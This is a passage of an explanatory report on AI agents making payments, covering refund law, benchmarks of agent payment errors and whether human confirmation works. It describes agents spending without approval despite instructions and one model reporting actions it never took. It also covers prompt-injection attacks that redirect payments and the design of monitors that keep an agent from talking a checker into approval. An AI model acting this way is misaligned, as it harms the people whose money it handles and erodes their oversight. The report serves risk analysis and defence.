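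The rules on wrong account numbers are more generous. If the agent invents a number that belongs to nobody, the receiving bank can't accept the order under the New York State Senate's *Misdescription of Beneficiary*, so the payment fails and the firm doesn't lose the money. If the number belongs to a stranger but the order names the real supplier, the receiving bank may rely on the number without comparing it with the name.

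The firm still doesn't have to pay if it proves that the stranger wasn't entitled to the money, unless its own bank proves it had warned the firm that banks may pay by number alone. A warning in a document the firm signed is enough, so a careful bank can protect itself when it opens the account. This exception also applies to hidden text if the fraudster kept the supplier's name and changed only the account number. If the firm does have to pay, it can try to recover the money from whoever received it.

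A firm can also shift some of the risk to its bank beforehand. Under Article 4A, the bank must comply with recorded instructions that restrict which orders it accepts. If the owner had told the bank to pay only listed accounts and it paid another, it could not rely on the security procedure to make her pay for an unauthorised order. But the bank can ignore instructions that conflict with its agreement with her or that arrive too late.

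She and the bank could also agree on a procedure for catching mistakes, such as a hold on payments to new accounts. Under the Minnesota Revisor of Statutes' *Erroneous Payment Orders*, a sender who followed such a procedure may avoid paying for an order to the wrong recipient if the bank would have caught the error by following it too. Without such an agreement, the Code tends to hold senders responsible for mistakes made by the systems they use. Public.Law's *N.Y. Uniform Commercial Code Law Section 4-A-206* holds a sender to the terms that a third-party communication system passed on, even if they differ from the terms she gave it. That rule concerns systems that relay orders, so it may not apply to an AI agent that writes them.

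### Britain

Under the Payment Services Regulations 2017, a British bank must normally refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day. The payer has up to 13 months to report it. She may have to bear the first £35 if someone used a lost or stolen card or login, and she can lose the whole refund if she was grossly negligent with her credentials. The bank can't prove that she authorised a payment merely by showing that someone used her credentials. Larger firms can agree to give up some of these protections, but consumers and very small firms can't.

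None of this helps much if the agent invents an account number. British law treats a transfer as correctly executed if it went to the account number in the instruction. The bank must make reasonable efforts to recover the money, but it doesn't owe a refund. Most banks check whether the payee's name matches the account before they send a transfer. If the agent receives a mismatch warning and pays anyway, the owner may never know about the warning.

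If hidden text in an email caused the payment, the owner could first claim that she never authorised it, since she had agreed to pay suppliers and not whoever sent the email. If the bank persuades the Financial Ombudsman or a court that she did authorise it, she could turn to the compulsory reimbursement scheme for authorised push payment fraud, in which someone is tricked into sending money. When the scheme began in October 2024, it covered up to £85,000 per claim, and banks could deduct up to £100. The firm could therefore recover at least £740 of its £840. The sending and receiving banks split the cost equally, so the bank that holds the fraudster's account has a reason to watch for him. Cooter and Rubin's aim of reducing losses supports this split, because the payer's bank can't inspect accounts at other banks.

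The scheme applies when a fraudster works to "manipulate, deceive or persuade a consumer", which here includes a very small firm, but in this case he deceived only software. RUSI warns that the payment could therefore fall outside both routes, because one excludes authorised payments and the other requires that a person be deceived.

It would be odd if the bank could refuse both claims, because it would have to argue that the agent stands in for its owner when it consents to a payment but not when a fraudster deceives it. If the agent is only the owner's tool, lying to it looks like a way of lying to her. Otherwise, its consent to the new account shouldn't count as hers. Criminal law has already dealt with a similar problem. Under the Fraud Act 2006, a false representation can be made to a machine with no human involved. The reimbursement rules have no equivalent provision, and adding one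 would be a fairly simple fix.

### The European Union

The refund rules in PSD2 resemble Britain's, but with €50 in place of £35. Under one rule especially relevant to agents, a payer who did not act fraudulently bears none of the loss from an unauthorised payment if the bank did not require strong customer authentication. A bank that uses an exemption to let an agent pay without the owner confirming on her phone therefore takes on more of the risk. This is an existing legal example of the liability position, since the bank may skip the check if it is prepared to cover the losses. But the rule applies only to unauthorised payments, so the bank can still argue that the owner's standing permission covered the invoice.

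Invented account numbers should be rarer in European transfers. An international bank account number (IBAN) contains two check digits, which catch any single wrong digit and would let through only about one in 97 random numbers. Since October 2025, banks in the euro area have also had to check that the payee's name matches the account and warn the payer if it doesn't. If a bank skips this check and the money goes to the wrong person as a result, the bank must refund the payer. If the payer goes ahead despite a warning, she bears the loss. The rule assumes that the payer reads the warning, and it isn't clear whether showing it to her AI agent would be enough.

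The new Payment Services Regulation will add refunds for consumers tricked by a fraudster pretending to be their bank. The Irish firm with the €840 invoice would not benefit, since it isn't a consumer and the fraudster pretended to be a supplier. Two other changes might help it. Banks will be liable if they fail to run proper fraud controls, and under the European Parliament's November 2025 summary of the deal, payments that a fraudster starts *or changes* are unauthorised. Hidden text that replaces an account number arguably changes a payment. But the negotiators were probably thinking of fraudsters who take over an account or alter an order on its way to the bank, so a court might not apply the rule to an order that already had the wrong account number when the agent wrote it.

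### Blockchains

A private wallet usually has no bank behind it, so nobody owes its owner a refund. The Consumer Bankers Association says it is unsettled whether Regulation E applies to cryptocurrency payments. It also warns that agents may route payments through newer systems, such as x402, to save money, and that those systems may lack the protections people expect from cards.

Inventing an Ethereum address does more harm than inventing a bank account number. A transfer to a bank account that doesn't exist fails, and the money comes back, but Ethereum accepts a payment to any address in the right format. An address made up at random almost certainly belongs to nobody, so nobody can recover the money and there is no recipient to ask or sue.

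If the agent followed instructions in hidden text, the owner can see the fraudster's blockchain address but usually can't identify him. Some stablecoin issuers can freeze tokens at an address, but the fraudster may have moved the money before anyone asks for a freeze.

### Claims against the agent provider

The refund rules mostly determine whether the payer or her bank bears a loss. If the payer bears it, she can still try to recover it from the provider. Goodwin thinks the real legal risk lies in these claims, and expects courts to decide them case by case from what the user said, how the agent interpreted it and what records exist. Contract terms can change the outcome. The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product, but it is unlikely to help because it covers individuals' injuries, property damage and lost data, not purely financial losses like a misdirected payment.

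When an agent invents an account number, current law in all three jurisdictions mostly leaves the loss with the payer, who can limit the agent's authority but can't improve the model. The argument for relying on liability therefore works best as a case for changing those rules, so that the provider bears more of the loss and has to produce its logs when a customer complains.

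## How often agents pay wrongly, and why

The choice between a ban, fixed limits and liability depends partly on how often agents get payments wrong. The error rates given earlier, such as one wrong invoice in 2,000, were hypothetical. Researchers have measured how often real models make mistakes, but mostly in simulated shops and banks, and often with planted traps. In these tests, the best current models rarely mishandle money, while others often do.

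### Small purchases by current models

*Agent Money Benchmark* (Chen, Hsieh and Fu, 2026) tested 12 models on the same 80 payment tasks. In each task, a client set a budget, and the agent had to buy data such as share prices and company filings, answer a question and submit an expense report. The researchers simulated the sellers, some of them dishonest, but the payments were real transfers of a dollar stablecoin through x402. The sums were tiny, and one task had a total budget of $0.024.

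The agents failed 175 of the 960 runs, and 119 runs (about 12%) included a payment or budget error.

| Model | Tasks passed, of 80 | Tasks with a payment or budget error | Tasks with traps passed, of 26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 79 | 0 | 26 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79 | 0 | 25 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 79 | 0 | 25 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 78 | 0 | 26 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 78 | 0 | 25 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 72 | 4 | 20 |
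| Beam 1.0 | 61 | 10 | 16 |
| GLM 5.3 | 60 | 19 | 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 58 | 12 | 7 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 56 | 20 | 12 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49 | 28 | 9 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 36 | 26 | 2 |

Two simple tricks caused most of the wrong payments. Agents paid in 52 of 108 cases when a seller asked for a second payment for data they had already bought, and in 60 of 343 cases when a seller quoted more than its own listed price. Neither trick requires hidden text or a stolen password, and a careful clerk could catch both by checking the receipts.

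Results differed sharply even between models from the same company. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 refused all nine repeat charges it encountered, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 paid all nine. The owner of the small firm may not know which model her agent provider uses, or when the provider switches to a cheaper one.

This test can count a payment as an error even when refusing it would cost more. In one task, a seller asked both Claude models for another $0.001 for a filing it had already sold them. Opus refused and bought the filing elsewhere for $0.010, while Sonnet paid the $0.001. Sonnet's run counts as a failure, although it spent $0.009 less in total than Opus's.

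The 12% figure is also a poor guide to ordinary shopping, because the researchers decided how many dishonest sellers the agents would meet. Each model did each task only once. A model with a true error rate of 3.7% would complete 80 tasks without an error about one time in 20, so a score of zero errors doesn't rule out a rate that high. At that rate, a firm paying 500 invoices a year would get about 18 of them wrong, if paying an invoice were as hard as one of these tasks.

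Chen and colleagues work for BlockRun, which runs the gateway the agents used to reach their models, so the company has an interest in agents that spend money. They recommend basing each model's spending authority on its measured performance. That seems sensible for ruling out GPT-6 Luna, but 80 tasks are too few to show that any model is safe.

### Keeping to a budget

Agents keep to a budget better when the user states it exactly. *ComboShoppingBench* (2026) tested 22 agent configurations on 291 tasks that involved putting together shopping baskets with coupons. When the user set a maximum, 85% of the baskets complied, but only 49% fell within the intended range when the user said "around" a certain sum, often because the agent spent too little.

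Nobody paid for these baskets, so the missing 15% is the share of bad proposals. A card with a hard limit would have blocked the baskets that cost too much, but not those that stayed under the limit and contained the wrong things, which are also common. Agents running on freely downloadable models filled the cart exactly as the shopper wanted in only 30% to 57% of trials in *Evaluating Open-Weight E-Commerce Agents with Environment-Grounded Verification* (2026). Qwen3.5-35B achieved the shopper's goal most often, but about one in nine items in its carts was an extra that didn't belong there.

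Another model in that test, Qwen3-30B, reported actions it had never taken at a rate of 0.158. With payments, this kind of hallucination could cause a different loss from an invented account number. If an agent reported an unpaid invoice as paid, the firm might owe a late fee. These are fairly small models, though, and the figure shouldn't be applied to the leading ones.

*BAGEN* (Lin, Wang et al., 2026) tested five frontier agents in four environments, asking them at each step to estimate how much more they would need to spend. The agents were consistently too optimistic and kept spending on tasks that were unlikely to succeed instead of warning the user early. Their skill at estimating correlated only weakly with their general ability (about 0.35). The budgets included the agents' own computing as well as the cost of their actions, so the result is only indirect evidence about payments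 to other people.

### Attempts to redirect a payment

In 2026, people competed for $6,500 in prizes by trying to talk a simulated bank's AI agent into sending money where it shouldn't. *APort Vault* (Uchibeke, 2026) then replayed their 4,371 attempts against 14 models, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and several smaller ones. When the rules allowed payments only to certain recipients, the models paid a forbidden recipient in 140 of 76,842 replays, or about one in 550.

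Uchibeke repeated the test with a conventional program that checked each transfer against the rules before it went out. No money reached a forbidden recipient in 69,297 replays. Of those replays, 25,370 still ended in a payment, so the program wasn't blocking everything.

Most attempts were useless and a few were quite good, so the rate of one in 550 doesn't mean that the next fraudster has a one in 550 chance. Only 73 of the 2,809 attempts made under those rules worked on any model, and two of the 790 contest sessions produced half of the forbidden transfers. A real fraudster could find an attack that works and send it to thousands of firms that use the same agent.

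The test also differs from the hidden-text case in ways that could make the true risk higher. The contestants typed messages to the agent directly, whereas the fraudster in the invoice case hides instructions in a document. The contestants also wrote their attempts for one agent and didn't adapt them to each of the 14 models. In addition, Uchibeke works for APort, and the program implements a specification from Uchibeke's earlier work. The result for the program is still believable, because software can easily compare a payee with a list, but it doesn't show that owners will write good lists.

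A list of approved payees also doesn't show whether a payment is due. Under the strictest of these rules, which allowed documented transfers to one approved recipient, 809 of 1,293 messages led all 14 models to request a payment, and the money went to that recipient. Uchibeke doesn't count these payments as failures, because the rules permitted them, and doesn't judge whether anyone should have made them.

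AgentDojo, a test from 2024, comes closer to the invoice case because it puts the attack in material the agent reads. It has 629 security cases, some involving a bank account, but its original results are for models that nobody would choose for payments now. *SoK* lists 12 routes by which a problem in one part of the system, such as a manipulated model, can harm another, such as a wallet. Some routes are supported by confirmed incidents or working demonstrations, and others mainly by reasoning from related research. The list helps designers decide what to defend, but it contains no estimate of how often any route succeeds.

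### Experiments with 2025 models

Three well-known experiments used models that developers have since replaced, so their error rates are out of date. The experiments still help us understand what kinds of mistakes agents make.

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft project, simulated a market with up to 100 customers and 300 businesses. The customers' agents searched, asked questions and paid, and the businesses' agents made offers. Each experiment ran five times. The models tested included GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

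Buyers chose the first offer they received 60% to 100% of the time, depending on the model and the market, and they almost never chose the third. This does no harm if the offers are equally good, but it rewards businesses for answering quickly rather than competing on price. When the search returned 100 businesses instead of three, the customers' total benefit fell by 4% with GPT-4o, by 44% with GPT-5 set to minimal reasoning, and by 65% with Claude Sonnet 4.

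Some of the simulated businesses also tried to manipulate the buyers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected, but with GPT-4o and two small open models, prompt injection often redirected every payment to the manipulative business. All the data were synthetic, and the agents couldn't learn from one purchase to the next.

*What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025) studied only how agents choose a product. The agent saw a page from a mock shop with eight products and put one in the cart. If the user named a budget, a colour or a brand, the newest models of the time made almost no errors in 50 trials per task and product category. If the user asked only for "a good" product, they sometimes missed an obviously better one. When one item was slightly cheaper and otherwise identical, GPT-4.1 failed to pick it about 9% of the time. When one item had a rating 0.1 stars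 higher, Claude Sonnet 4 missed it 29% of the time and GPT-4o 72%.

The team also shuffled the products in 500 scenarios per category and found that position on the page mattered. Telling the agent to ignore position didn't help much. An update to Gemini 2.5 Flash switched its preference from the bottom row to the top row, which suggests that test results for one version may not hold for the next. The mock shop had no product pages and took no payment, so a failure here means a slightly worse purchase rather than a misdirected one.

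*The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) examined how well different agents bargain and what users risk by letting them close deals alone, including breached budgets and overpayment. Nine models, including o3, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1, bargained with one another over 50 products such as cars, electronics and houses. Every pairing of buyer and seller negotiated over each product at five different budgets, for a total of about 20,000 negotiations. The buyer's agent agreed to pay more than its budget in 0.36% of cases with the best model, GPT-4o-mini, 2.7% with o3, and 11.76% with the worst, Qwen2.5-7B.

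These breaches happened only when the budget was below the retail price. In some cases it was below the seller's cost, so the agent should have walked away, but it closed the deal anyway. The budget was only an instruction to the model, and no bank or card enforced it. No money moved, and another model, GPT-4o, determined from the conversations when the two sides had a deal.

When the buyer could spend 20% more than the retail price, some agents paid above retail, often after telling the seller their budget. Larger budgets also generally led to smaller discounts, with a gap of nearly nine percentage points between the best and worst results. An agent told that its limit is £1,000 may therefore bargain less over an £840 invoice than it would with a limit of £850. An owner could avoid this by setting the limit at the bank and not telling the agent.

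### Cases with real money

For about a month in 2025, an AI agent that Anthropic named Claudius ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that the agent lost money and that staff talked it into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss. The agent used Claude Sonnet 3.7, which is now several generations old. Willison's *Project Vend* quotes the agent's instructions, which told it to generate profits and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below $0. Anthropic concluded that "we would not hire Claudius".

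The agent made up an account on Venmo, an American payment app, which is similar to inventing an account number, according to a news summary, Particle.news' *Anthropic Concludes Project Vend After Shopkeeping AI's Operational Failures*. Because the shop was taking money from customers, the risk was that their payments would not reach it. In a second phase with Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5, the shop made a profit, but The Decoder reports that people could still manipulate the agent and that it made legal errors. This was a single shop, run by the agent's developer, with customers who enjoyed teasing the agent, so it can show that a mistake is possible but not how common it is.

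Outside experiments, the clearest record of agents losing money concerns computing bills. *Token Budgets* catalogues 63 confirmed overruns from 21 software projects between 2023 and 2026. A typical cause is an agent repeatedly retrying a failed step, at a few cents each time, until the total reaches thousands of dollars. The money goes to the company that supplies the model, for work the model did, so these aren't payments to the wrong recipient. The catalogue includes only cases in which something went wrong, so it can't be used to calculate how often overruns happen.

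OpenAI's Operator bought a dozen eggs for $31 without asking its user, which is a better example of an unwanted payment, though a small one. Reports of large losses on blockchains need more care, because the ledger proves that a transfer happened but not whether a model, its owner or a thief caused it.

Some losses that people link to AI don't count as wrong payments by agents. The lending service Moonwell lost $1.78 million because of a wrongly configured price feed. Xia, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Toward Web 4.0* that a change to the affected software carried a tag showing that somebody had used an AI tool, but that Moonwell didn't blame AI-written code in its own investigation. Even if AI-written code had caused the loss, the error would have been in a program, not in a payment that an agent chose to make.

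### Which failures the evidence covers

The findings are spread unevenly across the four kinds of failure (hallucinated output, misread instructions, prompt injection and stolen credentials), and many fit none of the four.

| Failure | Main evidence | Still unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated output | The invented Venmo account; Qwen3-30B's reports of actions it never took | How often agents invent account numbers when they pay |
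| Misread or ignored instruction | 15% of baskets in *ComboShoppingBench* didn't comply with a stated maximum | How many such errors would get past a hard limit |
| Prompt injection and direct manipulation | 140 forbidden transfers in 76,842 replays by Uchibeke | How well attacks work when fraudsters adapt them to the agent |
| Stolen key or login | None from tests of models, because a thief doesn't need the model | How often thieves steal credentials from agents |
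| Overcharging and poor choices | 52 of 108 repeat charges paid in the test by Chen and colleagues | How often real sellers try this on agents |

The last row has the highest error rates. An agent that pays twice has accepted a bad deal. It hasn't necessarily misread anything, and the seller hasn't given it secret instructions. The first row, the invented account number, has the least evidence, even though it is the case people worry about most often when they discuss hallucination and payments.

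### Why a wrong account and a bad purchase need different remedies

Suppose the small firm's agent sends £840 to an account number it invented. A correct number existed before the payment, so a program could have compared the two without knowing what the firm wanted. The recipient has no right to the money, but on a blockchain there is usually no way to get it back, so the check has to come before the signature.

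Suppose the agent spends £840 on an office chair when a better one cost £700. The account number is right, the seller is real and the chair arrives, so every check on the payment passes, as it should. A clearer instruction, a better model or the right to return the chair would help. People may not even agree on which chair the agent should have bought. To create a test with a right answer, Allouah and colleagues had to make the products identical in everything except price or rating.

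The same applies to information that an agent buys and then uses badly. In a separate set of research questions, GLM 5.3 and GPT-6 Luna each paid $0.0075 for the same price data, but GLM's answer scored 87 out of 100 and Luna's scored zero. Any spending limit or payee list that allowed one purchase would also have allowed the other.

Overcharging falls between these cases. *Agentic Commerce Bench* (2026) describes a seller that has the correct web and payment addresses and offers a real service, but charges 30% more than its listed price. Identity checks don't catch this, because the seller's identity is genuine. Six of the 20 kinds of fraud in that benchmark work this way. Unlike the chair, an overcharge has a right answer that software can look up. Chen and colleagues suggest comparing each quote with the listed price and searching past receipts for the same item. The buyer also knows who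 the seller is and can demand the difference back, which is rarely possible when the money has gone to a stranger or a fraudster.

Sometimes the agent isn't at fault. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026), which tests merchants' websites instead of agents, points out that failures on live sites reflect both the agent's limits and what the site doesn't allow or disclose. If a hotel's booking page leaves out the tax, an agent with a £200 budget can't know whether a £190 room is within it. A rule requiring merchants to show the full price would fix this, whereas a better model would not.

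### No public error rate for real payments

Payment companies publish how many payments agents make, but no company or regulator seems to have published how many of them go wrong. Neither Alipay's claim of 300 million agent payments nor the reported 150 million x402 transactions comes with a count of errors. Ordinary fraud statistics don't provide one either, partly because a bank often can't tell whether an agent or a person sent a payment.

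This leaves a wide range of possible error rates. Alipay's payments would have included 300 errors at a rate of one in a million, and 20,000 at one in 15,000, which is roughly the rate at which checking an £840 invoice becomes worthwhile for the owner. We can't distinguish between these rates with existing tests. To show with 95% confidence that an agent makes fewer than one error in 15,000 payments, a tester would need about 45,000 payments in a row without an error.

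It's also unknown whether agents do better or worse than the people they replace, because none of these experiments gave the same invoices to a human clerk. We also don't know whether errors come one at a time or in bursts, when an update or a new way of tricking agents affects every customer of one provider on the same day. For an insurer or a bank, the risk of such bursts could matter more than the average error rate.

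An error rate is useful only if readers know what it counts. A rate per task doesn't show how many payments each task involved, and a rate per payment counts a lost penny the same as a lost £840. *E-Commerce Bench* (2026) has a better measure for fraud. In its test, 152 of the 576 suppliers are dishonest, and each agent is scored by the share of its spending that goes to them. A bank could calculate a similar share from refunds and complaints.

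Companies could also run controlled trials. In another experiment, Anthropic let agents trade people's belongings without asking anyone to approve the deals. It ran four versions of the market at once, and only one led to real exchanges. By comparing versions like these, companies can see how much of a result is luck, which they can't learn from a single real incident.

The largest companies could collect enough data quickly. At the rate it reported for one week in February 2026, Alipay handles 45,000 agent payments in about four minutes. Finding the errors among them would be harder, because customers don't complain about double charges they never notice.

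## Whether human confirmation catches wrong payments

Requiring human confirmation protects people only if they stop some of the wrong payments. The system has to request approval before sending the money, the screen has to show the actual payment, and the person has to notice what is wrong with it. If each step worked 90% of the time, independently, people would stop about 73% of wrong payments. If they noticed only one error in ten, they would stop at most 10%, however reliable the other two steps were.

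### Whether the agent asks

Operator, the OpenAI agent that bought a dozen eggs for $31, had instructions to get confirmation before the final step of any task with outside effects, such as submitting a purchase. Willison quotes these instructions in *ChatGPT Operator system prompt*. The agent did not need confirmation to add an item to a cart. Asking just before the purchase is sensible because the price and the seller are usually settled by then.

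OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) reports that, in a test on 607 tasks, Operator asked for confirmation in 92% of the cases where it should have. OpenAI had also run the agent without safeguards on 100 everyday tasks and counted 13 mistakes. Five were hard to reverse or possibly severe, including an order for the wrong food. OpenAI says confirmations cut the risk from mistakes by about 90%, but doesn't explain how it got that figure. It may be based on the 92% rate, which is close to it. If so, OpenAI is assuming that users catch every mistake they are asked to confirm.

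In the egg case, the user had asked only for a price comparison, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1028*, and OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguard had failed.

Agents soon got better at asking before making purchases. OpenAI (2025) reported in May that a new version of Operator asked before every financial transaction in its test set. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) gives scores of 100% for financial transactions and 94% for confirmations in general. Two earlier models had also scored 100% on transactions, so this test is no longer much use for comparing models.

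OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a harder test, set in simulated offices with ambiguous instructions, similar-looking items and complicated permissions. OpenAI ran each model with and without a written policy on when to stop for the user's approval.

| Model | Unauthorised transactions without the policy | With the policy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 33.5% | 5.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 24.6% | 4.6% |
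| GPT-5.6 Sol | 38.0% | 7.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 6.8% | 4.3% |

OpenAI deliberately made these tests difficult, so the rates don't apply to ordinary shopping. But even the best model sometimes spent money without approval, despite written instructions to ask first. The policy made a large difference to the older models. With it, Terra did almost as well as Astra.

This matters because the policy is only text given to the model, and OpenAI lets developers who build on its models customise it. The small firm's agent provider could therefore weaken the policy without the owner knowing. Users can also try to override it. When OpenAI tested "dots", its always-on agents, testers found weaknesses in how the agents sought confirmation. OpenAI changed the policy and reports that this mitigated the problems in the scenarios it tested, including some in which the user had told the agent never to ask for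 confirmation.

An agent that loses its instructions may fail to ask for confirmation, but this doesn't matter much if the bank or wallet asks instead. European banks already have to ask for confirmation of many payments, and their prompt appears regardless of what the agent does with its instructions.

### Whether the screen shows the real payment

A bank transfer has an amount, a name and an account number, which fit on a phone screen. Blockchain transactions can be much harder to display. Some are instructions to a program on the blockchain, written as a long string of characters that encodes which function to run and with what values. If the wallet can't translate the string, it shows the raw data or a hash, a short fingerprint of the data. Signing a transaction without being able to read it is called blind signing.

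The most costly example is the theft of about $1.5 billion from Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange, on 21 February 2025. The FBI later blamed North Korea. Bybit's staff were making a routine transfer out of a cold wallet, which keeps its keys offline. Several people had to approve the transfer, each with a separate hardware device.

Bybit's staff prepared the transfer on a web page run by Safe, which supplied the wallet software. The thieves had broken into a Safe developer's computer and used that access to change the page's code. The page showed the staff the transfer they expected but sent their devices a different transaction, which replaced the program controlling the wallet with one the thieves had written. The devices didn't show this in a form the staff could understand. The staff approved the transaction, and the thieves emptied the wallet.

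Human professionals, not an AI agent, made this mistake while moving an enormous sum. They needed a readable display that the thieves didn't control. Reading the web page more carefully or adding another approver who read the same page would not have helped.

A hijacked agent that describes a payment to its owner and asks for a "yes" is in the same position as that web page. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a way around a similar problem in the software that checks its coding agent's actions. The checker sees the user's messages and the proposed action, but Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't talk the checker into approving something. A payment screen could likewise show the amount and payee from the instruction itself and leave out the agent's account of them.

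Wallet developers have been working for years to make signing requests readable. An Ethereum standard called EIP-712 lets a wallet display labelled fields, such as "recipient" and "amount", instead of a hash. A newer proposal from Ledger, ERC-7730, adds a file for each blockchain program that tells the wallet how to describe the program's functions in ordinary words. Both help with well-known programs, but a labelled field can still contain raw data, and somebody has to write an accurate description of every program.

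In *AESP*, the signing software reads the recipient and amount from the transaction itself, rather than relying on the agent's claims, and checks them against the spending rules. It refuses to sign a bare hash. If it can't interpret a request, it sends the request to the owner for review. The owner probably can't interpret it either, so refusing the request would be safer.

#### True but unhelpful screens

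A confirmation screen can show the payment address accurately and still not prevent a wrong payment. OpenAI found in 2025 that Operator often misread Bitcoin addresses. Check characters in those addresses expose most such errors, but they don't flag a fraudster's address, because it is valid. In address poisoning, a fraudster creates an address whose first and last characters match one the victim often pays, then sends a tiny or fake payment so that the address appears in the victim's history. The victim copies it from there and confirms a payment to the address shown on the screen.

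*Blockchain Address Poisoning* (Tsuchiya et al., 2025) reports about 270 million address-poisoning attempts on two blockchains over two years. Roughly 6,600 succeeded, and the victims lost at least $83 million. Only about one attempt in 40,000 worked, but each one costs the attacker little. An Ethereum address has 40 characters after its prefix, and few people compare them all.

A user's confirmation can also cover more than the payment at hand. Many blockchain services ask for permission to take a certain token from the user's wallet, and the permission can be unlimited. *Penny Wise and Pound Foolish* (Wang et al., 2022) examined about 25 million of these permissions and found that 60% had no limit. Some users may have wanted this to avoid repeated prompts, but a person who thinks she is approving a $50 purchase may be giving a program access to everything she holds in that token. A simple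 ban on agents signing without human confirmation would allow this as long as the agent asked her to confirm.

### Whether the person notices

The best recent evidence on how well people judge approval requests comes from coding. Anthropic's agent Claude Code used to ask for permission before running commands, and Anthropic reported earlier in 2026 that users accepted 93% of these prompts. *The human in the loop illusion*, published in the newsletter Resilient Cyber, takes this as an admission that human oversight isn't working as designed.

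The approval rate alone can't show whether reviewers catch wrong payments. If 97 of every 100 proposals are good, a perfect reviewer approves 97 and rejects three, but so does someone who picks the three at random. To tell these reviewers apart, a researcher has to know which proposals were bad.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a 97% approval rate for permission prompts and describes a test of whether people refuse dangerous ones. A research company recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

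Anthropic's automated checker blocked 89% of the same commands, including 800 that people had approved. People stopped only six of the 116 commands it missed. If their mistakes had been unrelated to the checker's, they would have stopped about 16. This counts against Buterin's argument that humans and models fail in different ways. Perhaps the missed commands looked harmless to both people and the checker. In this test, requiring approval from both would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%.

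The 13.6% figure may not apply to payments. The testers were working in a test environment, where a mistake would not hurt them, and the owner of a small firm may check more carefully when £840 of her own money is at stake. A payee and an amount are also easier to understand than a shell command. Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomized when each tester saw the dangerous prompt, so the people who had already answered 50 prompts may simply have been faster clickers. The company was also justifying a decision to ask its users for confirmation less often. Nobody seems to have published a similar test with payments.

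The automated checker also makes mistakes. An earlier version missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the coding agent had gone too far. In the cases it missed, it had usually recognised the danger but wrongly decided that the user had consented. Anthropic warns against using the checker in place of careful human review when the stakes are high.

Older research agrees with the coding study, though its results are less dramatic. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999), students monitored instruments in a simulated flight task. When a computer aid failed to mention certain events, students using it responded correctly to only 59% of them, while students with the same instruments but no aid responded correctly to 97%. Similarly, an owner who trusts her agent to read invoices may stop reading them herself.

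Errors also become harder to spot as they become rarer. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to find tools in cluttered images. People missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when one image in 100 did. Fewer than one in 100 of a good agent's payments would be wrong, so improving the agent could make its owner worse at spotting the errors that remain.

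People don't ignore every warning. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) studied more than 25 million browser warnings. Users clicked through about 70% of Chrome's warnings about insecure connections, but no more than a quarter of the malware and phishing warnings in Chrome and Firefox. Anthropic found a similar contrast in its own product, where users rejected 3% of individual permission requests but 39% of the plans the agent submitted for approval. Users who reject a plan may only want something different, but they have probably read it.

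People also turn prompts off when they appear frequently. According to Anthropic, by June 2026, 62% of Claude Code users had either bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. A law could bar agent providers from offering such a button for payments, but users would then keep seeing the prompts they are most likely to approve without reading.

Some users who stop approving each step still supervise the agent by interrupting it. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports on a separate Anthropic study of millions of interactions, in which experienced users let the agent work alone for longer but interrupted it more often. Users can supervise payments this way only if they are told about each one some time before the money leaves.

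### Checks that add information or time

Checking the £840 invoice more carefully may not help the owner, because it looks right and she can't tell from the account number whose account it is. She needs information that the fraudster didn't supply.

A bank's warning that the payee's name doesn't match the account can help a person catch a wrong payment. SurePay, a Dutch company that sells payee-name checks, has reported that after banks in the Netherlands introduced them, misdirected payments fell by about two-thirds and fraud using false account details fell by about four-fifths. A seller's before-and-after figures can exaggerate the effect, and some fraudsters will have moved to other methods. Even so, this evidence for warnings is better than any available for a plain "approve" button.

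This is only partly evidence for human confirmation, though, because software makes the comparison and could refuse every mismatch automatically. A person helps in unclear cases, such as a supplier who trades as "Green's Bakery" but has an account in the name of J. Green. The check fails if the fraudster has opened an account in a convincing name.

Unlike a confirmation prompt, a delay gives the payer time to find out that a payment is wrong. In 2016, China's central bank ordered banks to hold most cash-machine transfers to other people for 24 hours, during which the payer could cancel. Since October 2024, British banks have been able to hold a payment for up to 72 extra hours if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud. It's hard to know how many losses either rule has prevented, because banks introduced other defences at around the same time. When an agent makes the payment, a delay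 helps only if the owner sees a notice of it.

### When a check is worth its cost

Checking a payment pays, on average, when

p × d × L > c

Here p is the chance that the payment is wrong, d is the chance that the person catches the error, L is the loss that nobody would otherwise recover, and c is the cost of checking.

Suppose, with invented figures, that 0.5% of an agent's payments are wrong and the owner catches half of the errors. Each check takes 30 seconds, which costs about £0.17 if she values her time at £20 an hour. Checking is then worthwhile if a wrong payment would lose her more than £68. If fatigue cuts the share of errors she catches (d) to 10%, that threshold rises to £340. The table adds the three rates from Anthropic's coding test as an illustration.

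| Chance of catching the error | Loss above which checking pays |
|---|---|
| 50% (invented) | £68 |
| 17% (coding test, early in a session) | £200 |
| 13.6% (coding test, overall) | £250 |
| 10% (invented) | £340 |
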